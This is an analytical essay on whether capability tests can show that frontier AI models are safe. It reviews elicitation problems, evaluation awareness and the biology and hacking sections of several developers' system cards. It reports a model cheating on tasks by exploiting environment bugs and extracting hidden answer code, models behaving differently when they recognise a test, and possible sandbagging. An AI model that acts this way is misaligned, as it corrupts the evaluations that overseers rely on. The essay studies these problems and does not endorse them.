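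Elicitation is only one of the things that could be wrong. If the developer is 95% confident in each of the six premises in Clymer and colleagues, and errors in them are independent, its confidence in the whole argument is about 74%, by the same multiplication that gave 60% for ten claims. To be 95% confident in the whole argument, it would need to be about 99.1% confident in each premise. If a premise is false, the argument no longer gives readers good reason to think the model is harmless, though it may be harmless anyway.

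The premises are not independent, since a careless red team will probably both overlook strategies and choose poor tasks. The developer could be 95% confident that all six premises hold if the errors always occurred together, and only 70% confident if they never did, so the figure of 74% is near the bottom of that range. But errors that occur together also mean that several results may give little more support than one. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* lists as a defeater that two of the inability claims in its worked safety case rest on the same method of proxy testing.

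### Why a failed test sets no upper limit

Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, argue that tests cannot set the upper limit on a model's ability that an inability argument needs. They can set a lower limit, because completing a task proves that a model can do at least that much. But a model that fails might still succeed with different prompts, tools or training, and testers have no principled way to tell when they have reached its best performance.

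Their main example comes from hacking. In one benchmark, GPT-4 Turbo exploited only 5% of buffer overflows, a common type of software flaw. Researchers on another project then gave the same model better scaffolding, and it exploited 71% on the first attempt and 100% when allowed several. A gain of that size would put even the first model in the running example, which solved three of forty exercises, ahead of the apprentices. Stein-Perlman, apparently writing about the same case, says that the model did not have dangerous hacking abilities. The conclusion that it was safe was correct, but the original score was not good evidence for it.

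A model may also learn a missing skill during a task, from information it reads or receives. Barnett and Thiergart point out that a model that narrowly fails every component of a dangerous task could therefore look safe and still complete the whole task.

Barnett and Thiergart accepted that tests could in principle show that people can't misuse a model. Testers would only need to be better than attackers at getting harmful results out of the model, not to find everything it could ever do. Testers can have advantages, such as a version of the model without safety training or permission to fine-tune it, but they lose these if attackers steal the weights or the developer publishes them. Barnett and Thiergart thought that testers could probably outdo amateurs but perhaps not states. They considered it extremely likely that the tests of the time missed important threats or failed to draw out the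 models' full abilities.

This is close to what Goemans and colleagues assume, since they judge the testers' effort by what the attacker in the risk model could foreseeably achieve. For the data analyst with $1,000, a fairly modest effort might be enough. The two papers therefore disagree less about misuse than their conclusions suggest, and the question is mostly whether testers have done better than the attackers they have in mind. But a data analyst can download tools that specialists have built, so testers have to keep up with the best published tools, not just with what an analyst could make alone.

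The template contains three replies to the problem of drawing out a model's full ability. One is documentation. Goemans and colleagues want developers to write up how they tried to get the best out of the model and give this to independent reviewers, together with transcripts of the test runs. Reviewers could then catch the most obvious mistakes, such as a model that stopped early or lacked a basic tool, though they would still miss a technique that nobody had thought of. Without such a record, readers can't judge a low score at all. Similarly, *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of academic papers that test AI models, treats a claim about ability as a claim about one test configuration unless it comes with a description of how the testers drew that ability out.

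Another reply is to set cautious thresholds, so that a model that is better than it looked is still not dangerous. In the worked example, a developer who expected the true score to be up to 2.4 times the measured one would have to lower the limit from 45% to about 19%. The model that solved eight exercises would then fail, and the one that solved three would still pass. If the developer expected a gain like GPT-4 Turbo's, from 5% to 71%, the limit would be about 3%, and a model that solved two of the forty exercises would exceed it. A cautious threshold therefore works only if the developer has some idea of how large the gap between the measured and true scores could be, and in published cases it ranges from a factor of two to a factor of twenty.

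The third reply is fine-tuning. If a model scores 20%, and a small amount of training on worked solutions raises this to 50% on new exercises, the model probably already had the ability. If the score stays near 20%, that is much better evidence of inability than the original score. This check works well for known hacking techniques, because people can write the solutions. Barnett and Thiergart object that it fails for attacks that no human has discovered, because there are no examples to train on. This objection matters less for an argument about data analysts than for one about an AI system acting on its own.

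### Three readings for one model

METR (2026) met a different difficulty in June 2026, when it tried to measure the time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, on software tasks. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes half of the time. The result depended heavily on how METR treated cheating, which it detected more often in Sol than in any public model it had tested with the same basic set-up. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using forbidden strategies instead of solving the task. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer.

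| How METR counted cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure (its standard method) | about 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out of the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | over 270 hours | not given |

The estimates range from just over a working day to nearly seven working weeks (270 hours), and the widest interval extends to more than five years of full-time work. METR does not regard any of these figures as a robust measurement of the model's abilities. Excluding the cheating left no data for several of the most informative long tasks, and 270 hours is far beyond what the tasks can reliably measure.

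Cheating makes even the lower limit uncertain. A model that finds the hidden answer has shown some skill, perhaps a worrying one, but not the skill the task was meant to measure. If the developer has the burden of proof, as in a safety case, the cautious choice is to count the cheating as success, and then the test sets no useful upper limit.

METR nevertheless concluded that the model would not enable fully automated AI research and did not reach OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for AI self-improvement. It based this on the long-term trend in AI abilities and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared with it, which both suggested that the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art. This inference is reasonable, but it differs from the one in the six premises, where a model is safe because it failed suitable tasks. METR's conclusion depends on the expectation that this model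 is much like the others, and partly on data from the company whose model it was judging. METR also notes that OpenAI had the right to review the post before publication, but says it did not change its conclusions as a result.

### Models that recognise tests

In 2024, Goemans and colleagues called sandbagging hypothetical and thought models at the time were very unlikely to be capable of it. To sandbag, a model has to recognise the test, have some reason to do badly, and be able to do badly on purpose. Research since then has dealt mostly with whether models recognise tests.

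*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) asked twelve models to sort 746 transcripts into tests and real use. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect sorting, and the newest models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each did better than their predecessors. Some of the apparent skill depended on which model had written the real-use transcripts, since every judge found Claude's the most like real use, so the researchers applied a correction for this. The study shows that models can tell tests from real use when asked, but not that they consider the question unprompted or act on the answer.

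The evidence on whether models act on recognising a test is mixed. Nayan, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, tested 37 smaller models whose weights are public. Twenty-four recognised tests better than chance. But the best score fell from 0.71 to 0.62 once format, such as multiple-choice questions, no longer gave the answer away, so part of the apparent recognition was a response to formatting. Recognising tests, behaving differently in them, and responding to attempts to steer that behaviour were only weakly related. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites work by Knecht and colleagues, who found that when reasoning models say they are being tested, it has little effect on what they do.

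None of these results shows a model deliberately scoring low on a test of dangerous abilities. But Nayan and colleagues found that, across 35 models, the average rate of complying with harmful requests fell from 18% to about 13% when the prompt mentioned that a grader would assess the response. If a model refuses more hacking exercises because it takes them for a test, its score will fall even if it isn't trying to hide its abilities. Testing a version of the model without safety training should remove most of this effect.

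Some evaluators already distrust their own results when a model recognises that it is being tested. According to *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), one outside evaluator declined to assess whether a frontier model was misaligned, because the model mentioned being tested so often that the evaluator considered its tests unreliable. That assessment would have covered the model's behaviour, not its abilities. Recognition is a smaller problem for an inability argument, since evaluators can check for hidden ability by fine-tuning. But the developer then has to run that check and publish the result, because it can no longer support C8.2 by saying that models are too simple to notice a test.

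## Do published capability reports contain the steps of the argument?

A developer that followed the hacking template would publish each claim, its evidence and the reasons why it might fail. Five questions show how near an ordinary capability report comes to this:

1. Does the developer name the risk model?
2. Does it explain why its tests can stand in for the harmful activity?
3. Does it say in advance what score would signal danger?
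4. Does it show that it drew out the model's full ability?
5. Does it say when the conclusion stops holding, for instance after a certain date or a certain amount of further training?

Biology is a good place to look for these steps, because OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all published biology results for their 2025 models and drew conclusions about safety from them. Zach Stein-Perlman's 2025 review compared Anthropic's and METR's scores for the same model. It also found that the companies usually did not explain why their results, which often looked strong, meant that the models were safe. He thought this problem was worst for biology and hacking.

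These three companies were the more open ones. Meta announced that it had tested its Llama 4 models for both dangers, and Amazon mentioned a little testing of its Nova models, but neither shared any results. In those cases readers have a conclusion but no evidence, so there is hardly an argument to reconstruct.

### OpenAI's o3

OpenAI (2025) released o3 and o4-mini in April 2025 and concluded in their system card that neither model reached its "High" threshold for biological and chemical weapons. The card makes the danger clear by defining the threshold as the ability to meaningfully help novices create known biological threats. A table in OpenAI's *Deep research*, the system card for a research tool, describes the resulting harm as more frequent or more likely bioterrorism by people outside governments.

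OpenAI also partly explains why its tests are relevant. One set of long questions covers five stages of making a weapon, from idea to release. Another covers tacit knowledge, which usually only people who have done the work have, at points where lacking it would hold an attacker back. OpenAI reports how well people did on three of the four tests.

| Test | Human score | Result for o3 |
|---|---|---|
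| Virology troubleshooting, 350 questions | 40% on average | Above the average, as were all models tested, including the older GPT-4o |
| Correcting faulty laboratory protocols, 108 questions | Experts' median 42%, experts' consensus 54% | Below the consensus; only the version with web browsing and no safety training avoided falling below the median |
| Tacit knowledge and troubleshooting | 80th percentile of PhD experts 63%, experts' consensus 80% | Above 63%, below 80% |

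The versions without safety training scored above 20% on the long questions at every stage. OpenAI says the test "is reaching saturation", which means that it will soon no longer distinguish stronger models from weaker ones.

Stein-Perlman wrote that o3 matched or substantially outperformed the experts on the three tests in the table. That is too strong for the protocol test, where most versions of o3 did worse than the median expert. But his main point still holds, which is that OpenAI doesn't say which of these human scores would count as dangerous, or how many tests a model would have to pass. OpenAI writes that several tests put its models "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices, but gives no reason for concluding that they can't do so yet.

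Outside evidence makes the omission more serious. *LLMs outperform experts on challenging biology benchmarks*, a study that ran each test ten times per model, found that o3 did twice as well as expert virologists on a text-only part of the Virology Capabilities Test. The biosecurity organisation SecureBio wrote the test, which covers troubleshooting virology experiments. According to Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, it is one of the three public tests that AI companies use most, and expert virologists with internet access average 22.1% on questions from their own specialities.

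A model that outperforms virologists at troubleshooting might still be of little use to a novice, who may lack the materials, the lab skills to follow the advice, or the judgement to ask the right question. Any of these would be a reasonable premise, but OpenAI does not assert one in the biology section, so readers can't tell which it believes.

OpenAI does state one premise openly. It found that the models can help experts plan how to reproduce a known threat, but calls this risk limited because such experts already know a great deal. Readers can dispute that premise. SecureBio, assessing later OpenAI models, concluded that their potential to help expert actors with sophisticated planning "remains a critical biosecurity consideration", partly because it had not tested whether the safeguards would stop a determined user.

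The cybersecurity section comes closer to a complete argument. OpenAI built two simulated networks and asked the models to break in. Neither model succeeded alone or with a rough plan, though both usually did when OpenAI gave them part of the solution code. OpenAI concludes that the models do not pose a high risk of autonomous attacks. It had made one network deliberately easy, which strengthens the evidence, but o4-mini reached every milestone on that network and failed only at the last step.

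OpenAI is vaguer about its capture-the-flag exercises. Given twelve attempts at each, o3 solved 59% of the professional-level exercises, and OpenAI judged that it had not succeeded "sufficiently". Stein-Perlman points out that Deep Research had solved 70%, and that OpenAI had not said what score would be high enough. Pattern Labs, an outside security company that OpenAI brought in, makes the clearest statement about a human attacker. It found that o3 solved 16 of 19 easy challenges, 7 of 13 medium ones and none of the 4 hard ones, and concluded that the model would give only limited help to a moderately skilled attacker.

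OpenAI also writes that its results are a lower bound. This is candid, but the biology and cybersecurity sections do not estimate how much more the models could do, or give a date or event after which OpenAI would repeat the tests on o3 itself. OpenAI does predict that future models will soon cross the biology threshold.

### Gemini 2.5 Pro and the Claude 4 models

Google DeepMind's report on Gemini 2.5 Pro, as Stein-Perlman describes it, omits even more about biology. DeepMind concluded that the model did not have dangerous abilities because it did not yet consistently or completely enable progress through the key bottleneck stages. It mentioned open-ended testing by experts but published results for only six multiple-choice tests, without human scores for comparison. Stein-Perlman could not tell whether DeepMind thought the model was weaker than a human expert or thought it would be safe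 even if it were stronger.

On the first reading, the model is safe because it knows too little, so higher scores would end the argument. On the second, a lack of knowledge was never the obstacle, so the six tests are almost irrelevant. Stein-Perlman was less critical of DeepMind's hacking results, which he thought were low enough to suggest safety even though DeepMind had not said what would change its conclusion.

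Anthropic reported on Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 together but reached different conclusions about them. According to a summary of Anthropic's *System card* for the two models, the biology section describes the threat models and reports about ten kinds of test, including trials of whether people could plan a weapon better with the model's help. Anthropic could not rule out that Opus 4 had reached the ability for which its policy then required stronger protections, known as ASL-3, and released the model with those protections. It therefore gave up the inability argument at that level for Opus 4 but kept it for Sonnet 4, which it said stayed below the thresholds of concern.

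Stein-Perlman's objection concerns Sonnet 4. Anthropic gave thresholds for many tests, which is more than OpenAI or DeepMind did, but it mostly did not say what the thresholds meant or which tests its conclusion depended on. It repeatedly observed that Sonnet 4 was less capable than Opus 4, but this doesn't show that Sonnet 4 was safe, because Opus 4 might have been well above a safe level of capability.

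For the previous model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Anthropic had called one of the tests, its version of the biology test LAB-Bench, saturated and no longer valid for ruling out danger. Stein-Perlman reports that Anthropic used the test again for the Claude 4 models, said that both were below the threshold, and did not mention its earlier verdict. There may be an innocent explanation, such as a rule that the team must report the same tests every time. But a reader who saw only the newer report would count the result as evidence of inability, even though Anthropic had already judged that the test could not provide it.

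His hacking example is similar. Opus 4 solved two of four network exercises, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet had solved none. On three harder simulated networks, Anthropic said only that Opus 4 generally did better than its predecessor, which had already passed two of them. Anthropic then ruled out dangerous hacking ability in Opus 4.

These examples come from one critic, Stein-Perlman, who says he picked his cases of weak elicitation because public information does not allow a systematic analysis. The closest thing to one is Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), which lists what each developer had disclosed about its testing methods by July 2025. Anthropic and OpenAI had both tested versions of their models without safety training, but neither had reported training a model further on the dangerous subject or on the test tasks. The other entries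 under that heading are "none mentioned" or "no tests reported".

This matters because one of Clymer and colleagues' six premises depends on such training. According to the institute, no company had published evidence for that premise as of mid-2025. The comparison covers only what companies disclosed, so a company could have done the training without reporting it, though it would have had little reason to hide a reassuring result.

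### Claude Opus 5.5 and novel biological weapons

By 2026, Anthropic's argument concerned a higher threshold. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published on 22 September, distinguishes two levels of ability in chemistry and biology. CB-1 covers known weapons and resembles the 2024 policy's threshold, which was the ability to help people with a basic technical background. CB-2 is the ability to replace the scarce experts a team would need to develop new weapons. Anthropic treats Opus 5.5 as having reached CB-1 but not CB-2.

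In the card's summary, Anthropic supports the CB-2 conclusion by comparing Opus 5.5 with Claude Mythos 5.1, a slightly older model. Opus 5.5 differed only modestly from Mythos 5.1 across Anthropic's tests, and it did not improve on several of the weaknesses that Anthropic had considered disqualifying in Mythos 5.1. Anthropic says these weaknesses limit the model's ability to substitute for experts. The conclusion therefore depends mostly on what Anthropic established about the older model.

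Anthropic specifies the risk model well in the system card for Mythos 5.1. The attacker is a well-resourced team, and the harm is a new weapon that the team designs and deploys from start to finish, including testing and dissemination. The model would cross the threshold if it let the team do this without recruiting one of a small number of world-leading specialists. Anthropic says Mythos 5.1 can't replace such a specialist because it has few new ideas, judges strategy poorly, is badly calibrated on technical matters, and makes mistakes that take considerable expertise to catch.

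Most of this comes from experts who worked with the model and then scored its help from 0 to 4. A score of 2 means it saves an expert meaningful time, and 4 means it provides rare, crucial insights like those of a world-leading expert. The biologists' median score was 2. Two of the chemists found the model comparable to a knowledgeable expert, and a third gave it 0. No expert has yet given any Anthropic model a 4.

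A reader can easily connect the top rating to the threshold, since both refer to world-leading specialists. This links the test to the danger better than anything in the 2025 reports. But Anthropic doesn't state a decision rule, so it is unclear whether one rating of 4 would be enough or whether the median would have to reach 4. Three chemists gave ratings as far apart as 0 and 3, so the choice of rule could decide the outcome.

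Another exercise, run by the outside organisation Frontier Design Group, was less reassuring. Five teams, each with an expert in using AI models, had sixteen hours to plan a defence against an imaginary engineered crop disease. Two teams included specialists in plant disease and three had general microbiologists. The specialists' teams scored slightly higher, but the graders could not reliably tell the two kinds of plan apart, and the best generalist team beat one of the specialist teams on every measure. Seven of nine participants thought the task would have been impossible without the model. Frontier Design Group concluded that generalists largely overcame the expertise gap in this scenario, and Anthropic agrees.

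CB-2 is about closing that kind of gap. Anthropic can plausibly reply that the specialists still did modestly better, that five teams is a small sample, and that a plant pathologist with a doctorate is not one of the few world-leading experts the definition refers to. But the result is evidence against inability, and the conclusion depends on giving that evidence less weight than the experts' ratings.

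The weaknesses may depend partly on which version of the model Anthropic tested. Its experts used an earlier copy without safety training. Anthropic writes that problems such as guessed figures and overconfident plans may be more pronounced in that copy, and that it is working on remedies. This bears on two of the five questions. If the released model makes fewer of these errors, an attacker who got round its refusals would have a better assistant than the experts did. And the argument holds only until Anthropic's remedies work, because its conclusion rests on the weaknesses they are meant to fix.

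*Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment, agrees that the model probably does not reach CB-2, but objects that the decision relies on a small number of human experts, perhaps fewer than ten. The reviewers also suspect that Anthropic did not get the model's best performance on one automated test, which involves working out how RNA sequences behave from a small set of measurements and then designing better ones. People had two to three hours for this test. The model had two hours of tool use and a million tokens (the units of text that a model processes), which the reviewers price at $50. They estimate that the people had two to ten times the model's resources. More computing might not have changed the score, but Anthropic could settle the matter by publishing results at several budgets.

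### Arguing from one model to the next

Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 5, which came out before Mythos 5.1, is a purer example of the method of comparison. Because Opus 5 did not exceed the abilities of the earlier Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic used only automated tests, without expert sessions. It stated benchmarks for the tests, as the third question requires, and Opus 5 passed several of them. On the RNA task, for example, Opus 5 beat the benchmark based on the 75th percentile of 57 people from the US job market in machine learning for biology.

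Anthropic calls the RNA test a "necessary but insufficient" indicator that a model can design new biological sequences. Opus 5 did well on it, so the reason for calling the model safe has to come from something other than this test.

Anthropic compared Opus 5 with Mythos 5 in a small experiment, giving each model 24 hours and $10,000 to design 30 proteins that would bind to one muscle-regulating protein but not to a near-identical one. Mythos 5 delivered all 30. Opus 5 tried twice, delivering 17 unranked designs in one attempt and none in the other, and kept getting stuck checking its own work. From this, Anthropic concluded that Opus 5 was the weaker model and therefore also below CB-2. Anthropic says it has not run such experiments at scale, and it tested an early version of Opus 5. One Mythos 5 run and two Opus 5 runs are weak evidence for that conclusion, particularly as Opus 5 equalled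 or slightly beat Mythos 5 on many of the automated tests.

The benchmark is also lenient because Anthropic compares human scores with the model's average over eight attempts. The higher benchmark compares that average with the best person's score, so a model whose best attempt beat everyone could still fall short. An attacker would care more about the best attempt, although in biology it may take laboratory work to identify it.

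Arguments from comparison are sound when the new model is weaker than the old one in every relevant way. Anthropic argued this way about automated AI research for Claude Sonnet 5, reporting in the model's card that it did worse than Mythos 5 on every automated test. The argument is weaker when the new model is about as good or slightly better, because small gains add up. If danger begins at 100 on some scale, the first model scores 90, and each successor scores 3% higher than the last, the fourth successor crosses the threshold. Anthropic guarded against this by repeating expert testing with Mythos 5.1, which gave it a new baseline one step before Opus 5.5.

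The earlier starting point was already uncertain. In the card for *Claude Fable 5* and Mythos 5, Anthropic called its CB-2 judgement "much less clear" than for previous models, and added that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly uplift well-resourced attackers. The CB-2 threshold is about replacing experts, so a model can stay below it and still give such attackers a lot of help. A strict inability argument would have to rule out that help too. Anthropic does not claim to rule it out, and it releases Opus 5.5 with the expanded biological safeguards it had already used for Fable 5 and its successor.

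Zvi Mowshowitz, who reviews system cards in a newsletter, writes in *Claude Opus 5* that the reasoning for Opus 5 makes sense if somebody has confirmed that half the price and a higher speed make no difference. That condition is reasonable, because an attacker with a fixed budget gets twice as many attempts from a model that costs half as much.

As far as Anthropic's public statements show, outside testers have not checked the biology conclusion for Opus 5.5. *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) names Frontier Design and METR as external evaluators but does not specify what each one covered. METR (2026) says its work was about AI research and was not meant to verify compliance with any threshold in Anthropic's policies. METR drafted the summary that appears in the system card, Anthropic could edit the text, and METR approved the final version.

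### OpenAI's newer reports

OpenAI, like Anthropic, now combines safeguards at the lower level with an inability claim at the higher one. *GPT-Rosalind-5.5*, its 2026 system card for a model specialised in biology, reports that the model meets OpenAI's High threshold but falls below Critical, which concerns helping experts to develop novel threats.

It also relies on a comparison. OpenAI built GPT-Rosalind-5.5 by further training its general model, GPT-5.5. It says the two have comparable abilities outside biology, so it leaves out the results for those abilities. Part of the argument about the biology model is therefore in the GPT-5.5 card. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *GPT 5.5*, found that card thin and wrote that he was not at all confident its tests would detect a new dangerous ability. He still thought the model unlikely to pose big new risks, based on his overall impression, including how people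 were reacting to it. Many informed readers would share that conclusion, which again rests on something other than the published tests.

### The answers side by side

The table gives short answers to the five questions for the biology parts of these reports. The entries for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 rely mostly on Stein-Perlman, whose review did not cover expiry. The Gemini report is well over a year old, so it shows how Google reported in 2025 but is little evidence of its practice since.

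| Report | Risk model | Why the tests fit | Danger score in advance | Elicitation | When it lapses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 (April 2025) | Yes: novices, known threats | Partly: tests follow stages of making a weapon | No: human scores, but no limit | Described as a lower bound | No date or condition |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (2025) | Partly: "bottleneck" stages | No | No | Not shown | Not assessed |
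| Claude Sonnet 4 (2025) | Yes | Unclear which tests matter | Many, mostly unexplained | No further training on the subject mentioned | Not assessed |
| Claude Opus 5 (2026) | Yes | Yes, as necessary but insufficient signs | Yes, and the model passed several | Best result among several versions | Falls if the judgement on Mythos 5 falls |
| Claude Mythos 5.1, the basis for Opus 5.5 (2026) | Yes, in detail | Yes, for expert ratings | Implied by the rating scale | Expert users, possibly a weaker version | Falls if the weaknesses go away |

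Of the argument's steps, developers state the risk model best, and it has become more precise since 2025. They are weakest on elicitation and expiry. Outside readers are also least able to judge these two premises, because they depend on what the testers tried and what other people will invent later.

Even a published threshold can change between reports. Anthropic tests whether its models can evade the safety screening at DNA suppliers. In the Opus 5 card, the result signals high concern if the model evades all screening methods for at least one of ten pathogens. In the Mythos 5.1 card, the model has to do so for all ten. Anthropic may have been correcting an earlier description, and it plans to drop the test because it doubts that the results reflect real success. But a reader who applied the Opus 5 threshold to Mythos 5.1 would have used a different standard from Anthropic's.

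### Why developers leave steps out

Developers give several reasons, including security, for publishing less than the whole argument. Detailed accounts of where a model helps with a weapon, and where it fails, could be useful to an attacker. Anthropic has long kept sensitive details out of its public summaries. The published version of its August *Risk Report* (2026) has redactions, and the company lists their scope there among its recent policy changes.

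Another reason to withhold details is that test questions stop working once they are published. They may end up in a model's training data, or the model may look up the answers, and it can then score well without having the ability. OpenAI stresses that its tacit knowledge questions are unpublished, and Anthropic says the same of the sequences in its RNA task. Anthropic also argues that the effort spent on testing should be proportionate. It may skip expensive studies for models that do not push the frontier, because the results are unlikely to change its assessment. Where protections are already in place, it may spend less time determining whether a model has crossed a threshold. It adds that getting the most out of a model is difficult and error-prone even for experienced researchers, although that is also a reason to describe how its testers tried to do so.

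These are good reasons to withhold questions, protocols and attack details, but they don't cover most of what is missing. Stating that a score above the experts' median would count as dangerous gives an attacker almost no help, and Anthropic itself publishes a limit of 0.80 for its long virology tasks without publishing the tasks. Its August Risk Report goes much further on a different subject, the risk that its models pursue goals of their own. The contents list sets out a "core argument" of eight claims, including that models are unlikely to have strong covert abilities and that the threat modelling is sufficient, followed by a list of ways the assessment could be wrong. A developer can therefore choose to publish its premises.

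### What a fair reader can supply

Some missing premises are easy to fill in and not open to serious dispute. A reader of the o3 card can work out that OpenAI is worried about a novice with a known pathogen and that the four tests follow the stages of such a project. The reader can also work out that a model doesn't cross the danger line just by beating the average person on virology questions, because GPT-4o did that too. For Mythos 5.1, a reader can supply the link between a rating of 4 and the CB-2 threshold.

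Other gaps let readers draw opposite conclusions from the same results. If a reader of the o3 card assumes that a model becomes dangerous when it passes the experts' consensus score, the model is below the threshold on both tests for which OpenAI gives that score. If another reader sets the threshold at the median expert on protocols and the 80th percentile on tacit knowledge, the version of o3 with web browsing and no safety training is at or over it on both. OpenAI might discount the browsing result because the model could have found answers online, but a novice would have access to the same internet. Nothing in the biology section establishes which threshold is right, so each reader would be making up the argument's most important premise.

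The Gemini report leaves out the most, since readers would have to supply both the limit and the comparison with human ability. For Sonnet 4, they would have to guess which tests Anthropic was relying on, and they might well have chosen the saturated one.

The premises a reader has to invent for Opus 5.5 are narrower. The reader has to decide how much the model could differ from Mythos 5.1 before the difference stopped being modest. Anthropic says that several disqualifying weaknesses did not improve, which suggests that others may have. Any such improvements don't matter if a single remaining weakness is enough to keep a model below CB-2, but they might matter a lot if it takes all the weaknesses together, and the card's summary is compatible with both. The reader also has to decide how much of Anthropic's confidence comes from what the model cannot do and how much from the safeguards, which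 would remain if the inability claim were wrong.

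## Can an argument be scrutinised if nobody has written it down?

Readers of the o3 and Claude Opus 5.5 system cards had to supply some of the premises themselves. Safety engineers were complaining about documents like these long before anyone tested an AI model for dangerous abilities. In *A Systematic Approach to Safety Case Management*, Tim Kelly of the University of York wrote that "evidence without argument is unexplained" (Kelly, 2003). He had reviewed a number of safety cases and often found long analyses, sometimes with hundreds of pages of tables about how parts could fail, but very little on why this showed the system to be safe, so readers often had to guess at the argument.

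Kelly also records a use of the term that helps people who defend capability reports as they stand. Some standards treat a safety case as a logical concept, so saying that a system has one means that it is acceptably safe. In that sense a harmless model has a safety case even if its developer publishes nothing, but readers then cannot find out that the model is harmless. In the other sense a safety case is a document. Kelly warns that a company can have a document called a safety case and still have no safety case if the document contains no compelling argument.

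### Objections from safety engineers

Khlaaf and West (2025), of the AI Now Institute, which studies the effects of AI on society, think AI companies have changed what "safety case" means. Their paper, *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, is mainly about military systems, where the term suggests that a system meets established standards. On their account, elected bodies and regulators first decide how much risk society will tolerate, engineers then express this as a threshold, and the safety case finally shows that a particular system meets it. One common kind of threshold, the safety integrity level, limits how often a protective system may fail when it is needed. At the third of the four levels, the limit is between 0.01% and 0.1%.

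Khlaaf and West object to a passage in Google DeepMind's safety framework about a target for safeguards "set based on a safety case". If the safety case produces the target, it can't also show that the system meets a target somebody else chose. They want setting the target kept separate from showing that the system meets it. Their reason comes from Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer who pioneered risk analysis and thought that in a democracy technical experts should measure risks and leave others to decide which ones to accept.

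This objection also applies to the hacking template, which leaves someone else to decide the acceptable level of cyber risk. According to Khlaaf and West, governments have not yet agreed on such a limit for AI, so in practice the company that wants to release the model sets it. Writing the argument out would show readers that the company had made a choice, though it would not solve this problem.

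Khlaaf and West also deny that capability tests are a form of safety analysis. In safety analysis, engineers start from a stated use and ask what could go wrong, including through the system's own failures. Aviation authorities, for example, certify a particular aircraft design against particular requirements rather than vehicles in general.

A defender can answer that an inability argument doesn't need a stated use, because if a model is too weak to help attack a water company in any realistic setting, the setting doesn't matter. This works for deliberate attacks but not for accidents, which a model's weakness can cause. Suppose the water company used the model from the running example to advise its own operators. The model's poor grasp of computer networks would make it less useful to an attacker but more likely to mislead the operators. A developer that writes only that the model is "safe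 to release" hasn't told readers which kind of harm it means.

Feakins and colleagues argue that safety arguments for frontier AI start too late. In their reading, safety cases mostly present a system as safe because its developer tested it at the end and found nothing wrong. Aircraft makers also run tests, for example to see what a bird strike does to a propeller, but they base their safety claims on decisions engineers made throughout development.

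Their example is about weapons knowledge. The developer would record that the model learned about dangerous substances from its training data, that nobody can remove all of this, and that later training makes the model refuse harmful requests, but not reliably. The developer would then add further protection, and a "risk owner" would decide whether to accept the remaining risk.

The equivalent for an inability argument would be an explanation of why the model is weak. The developer with the forty exercises might have kept detailed hacking material out of the training data, or it might have trained a small model. The score could be the same either way, but only in the first case would the developer have some reason to expect a larger successor to be weak as well. Feakins and colleagues say that testing at deployment alone would be insufficient in any other safety-critical industry. They support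 this by comparison with those industries, not with evidence of how AI systems have turned out.

Barnett and Thiergart (2024) accept the tests but want developers to defend the reasoning around them. *Declare and Justify*, which preceded their work on upper limits, states the unwritten premise much as the defenders do. That premise depends on assumptions about routes to harm, proxy tasks and elicitation, which Clymer and colleagues also include in their six premises.

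They propose that regulators make developers publish a list of such assumptions and justify each one, leaving out anything that would alert attackers to new methods. Outside experts would review the justifications. If the justifications were inadequate, the developer could still publish its scores, but it could not draw conclusions from them beyond the tests themselves. For a high-risk system, development would stop unless the reviewers judged that the assumptions held "with very high probability".

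Barnett and Thiergart don't say how high that is. But they see no clear way to justify the assumptions for AI systems that cause harm by acting on their own, so their rule would come close to forbidding the inability argument for that kind of risk.

### What readers lose

Leaving the premises unwritten causes at least four problems. The most obvious is that a critic has nothing definite to rebut. Suppose the critic points out that many real break-ins begin with a stolen password, which none of the forty exercises involves. The developer can reply that it never claimed the exercises covered such attacks and was relying on something else. If there are two plausible readings of each of three premises (how the exercises relate to real attacks, what score counts as dangerous and how hard the testers tried), the report is compatible with eight arguments, and refuting one would leave seven.

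In a written safety argument, as Hawkins, Kelly and colleagues describe it, the developer states what would count as dealing adequately with each hazard, then identifies the evidence that it has done so. Readers then know what each test is for. Without such an argument, readers of the Claude Sonnet 4 results had to guess which tests mattered.

Readers can also see what is missing from a written list. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* reviews Anthropic's new policy and its first Risk Report. The company had organised the report by type of catastrophic risk, so the review could point to absent types and propose a section called "Risks Not Considered". Anthropic would have had to explain there why it left each one out, in some cases in a sentence or two.

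Unwritten premises can also change after the results come in without anyone outside noticing. Suppose that dangerous models score below the developer's limit one time in ten, and harmless models nine times in ten. The verdict "below the limit" then favours harmlessness by nine to one. Now suppose that when a model exceeds the limit, the developer finds a reason to raise the limit above the model's score half of the time. A dangerous model would now get the same verdict 55% of the time and a harmless one 95% of the time, so the verdict would favour harmlessness by less than two to one. The developer could be acting in good faith each time, because most tests have something wrong with them. But readers who saw only the final verdict would give it far too much weight.

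A developer can also adjust a model until it passes its tests. In *nostalgebraist's shortform*, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist suspects that something like this happened with the Claude 4 models. Anthropic's system card describes running the same tests on many snapshots of a model during training and using the results to guide the training. From this, nostalgebraist infers an "implicit stopping rule" of continuing until enough tests pass and then releasing that version. Any released version would then mostly pass by construction, so its good results would be weaker evidence. The tests measured misalignment rather than capability, and Anthropic may have followed some other rule, but it could have settled the question by writing its rule down.

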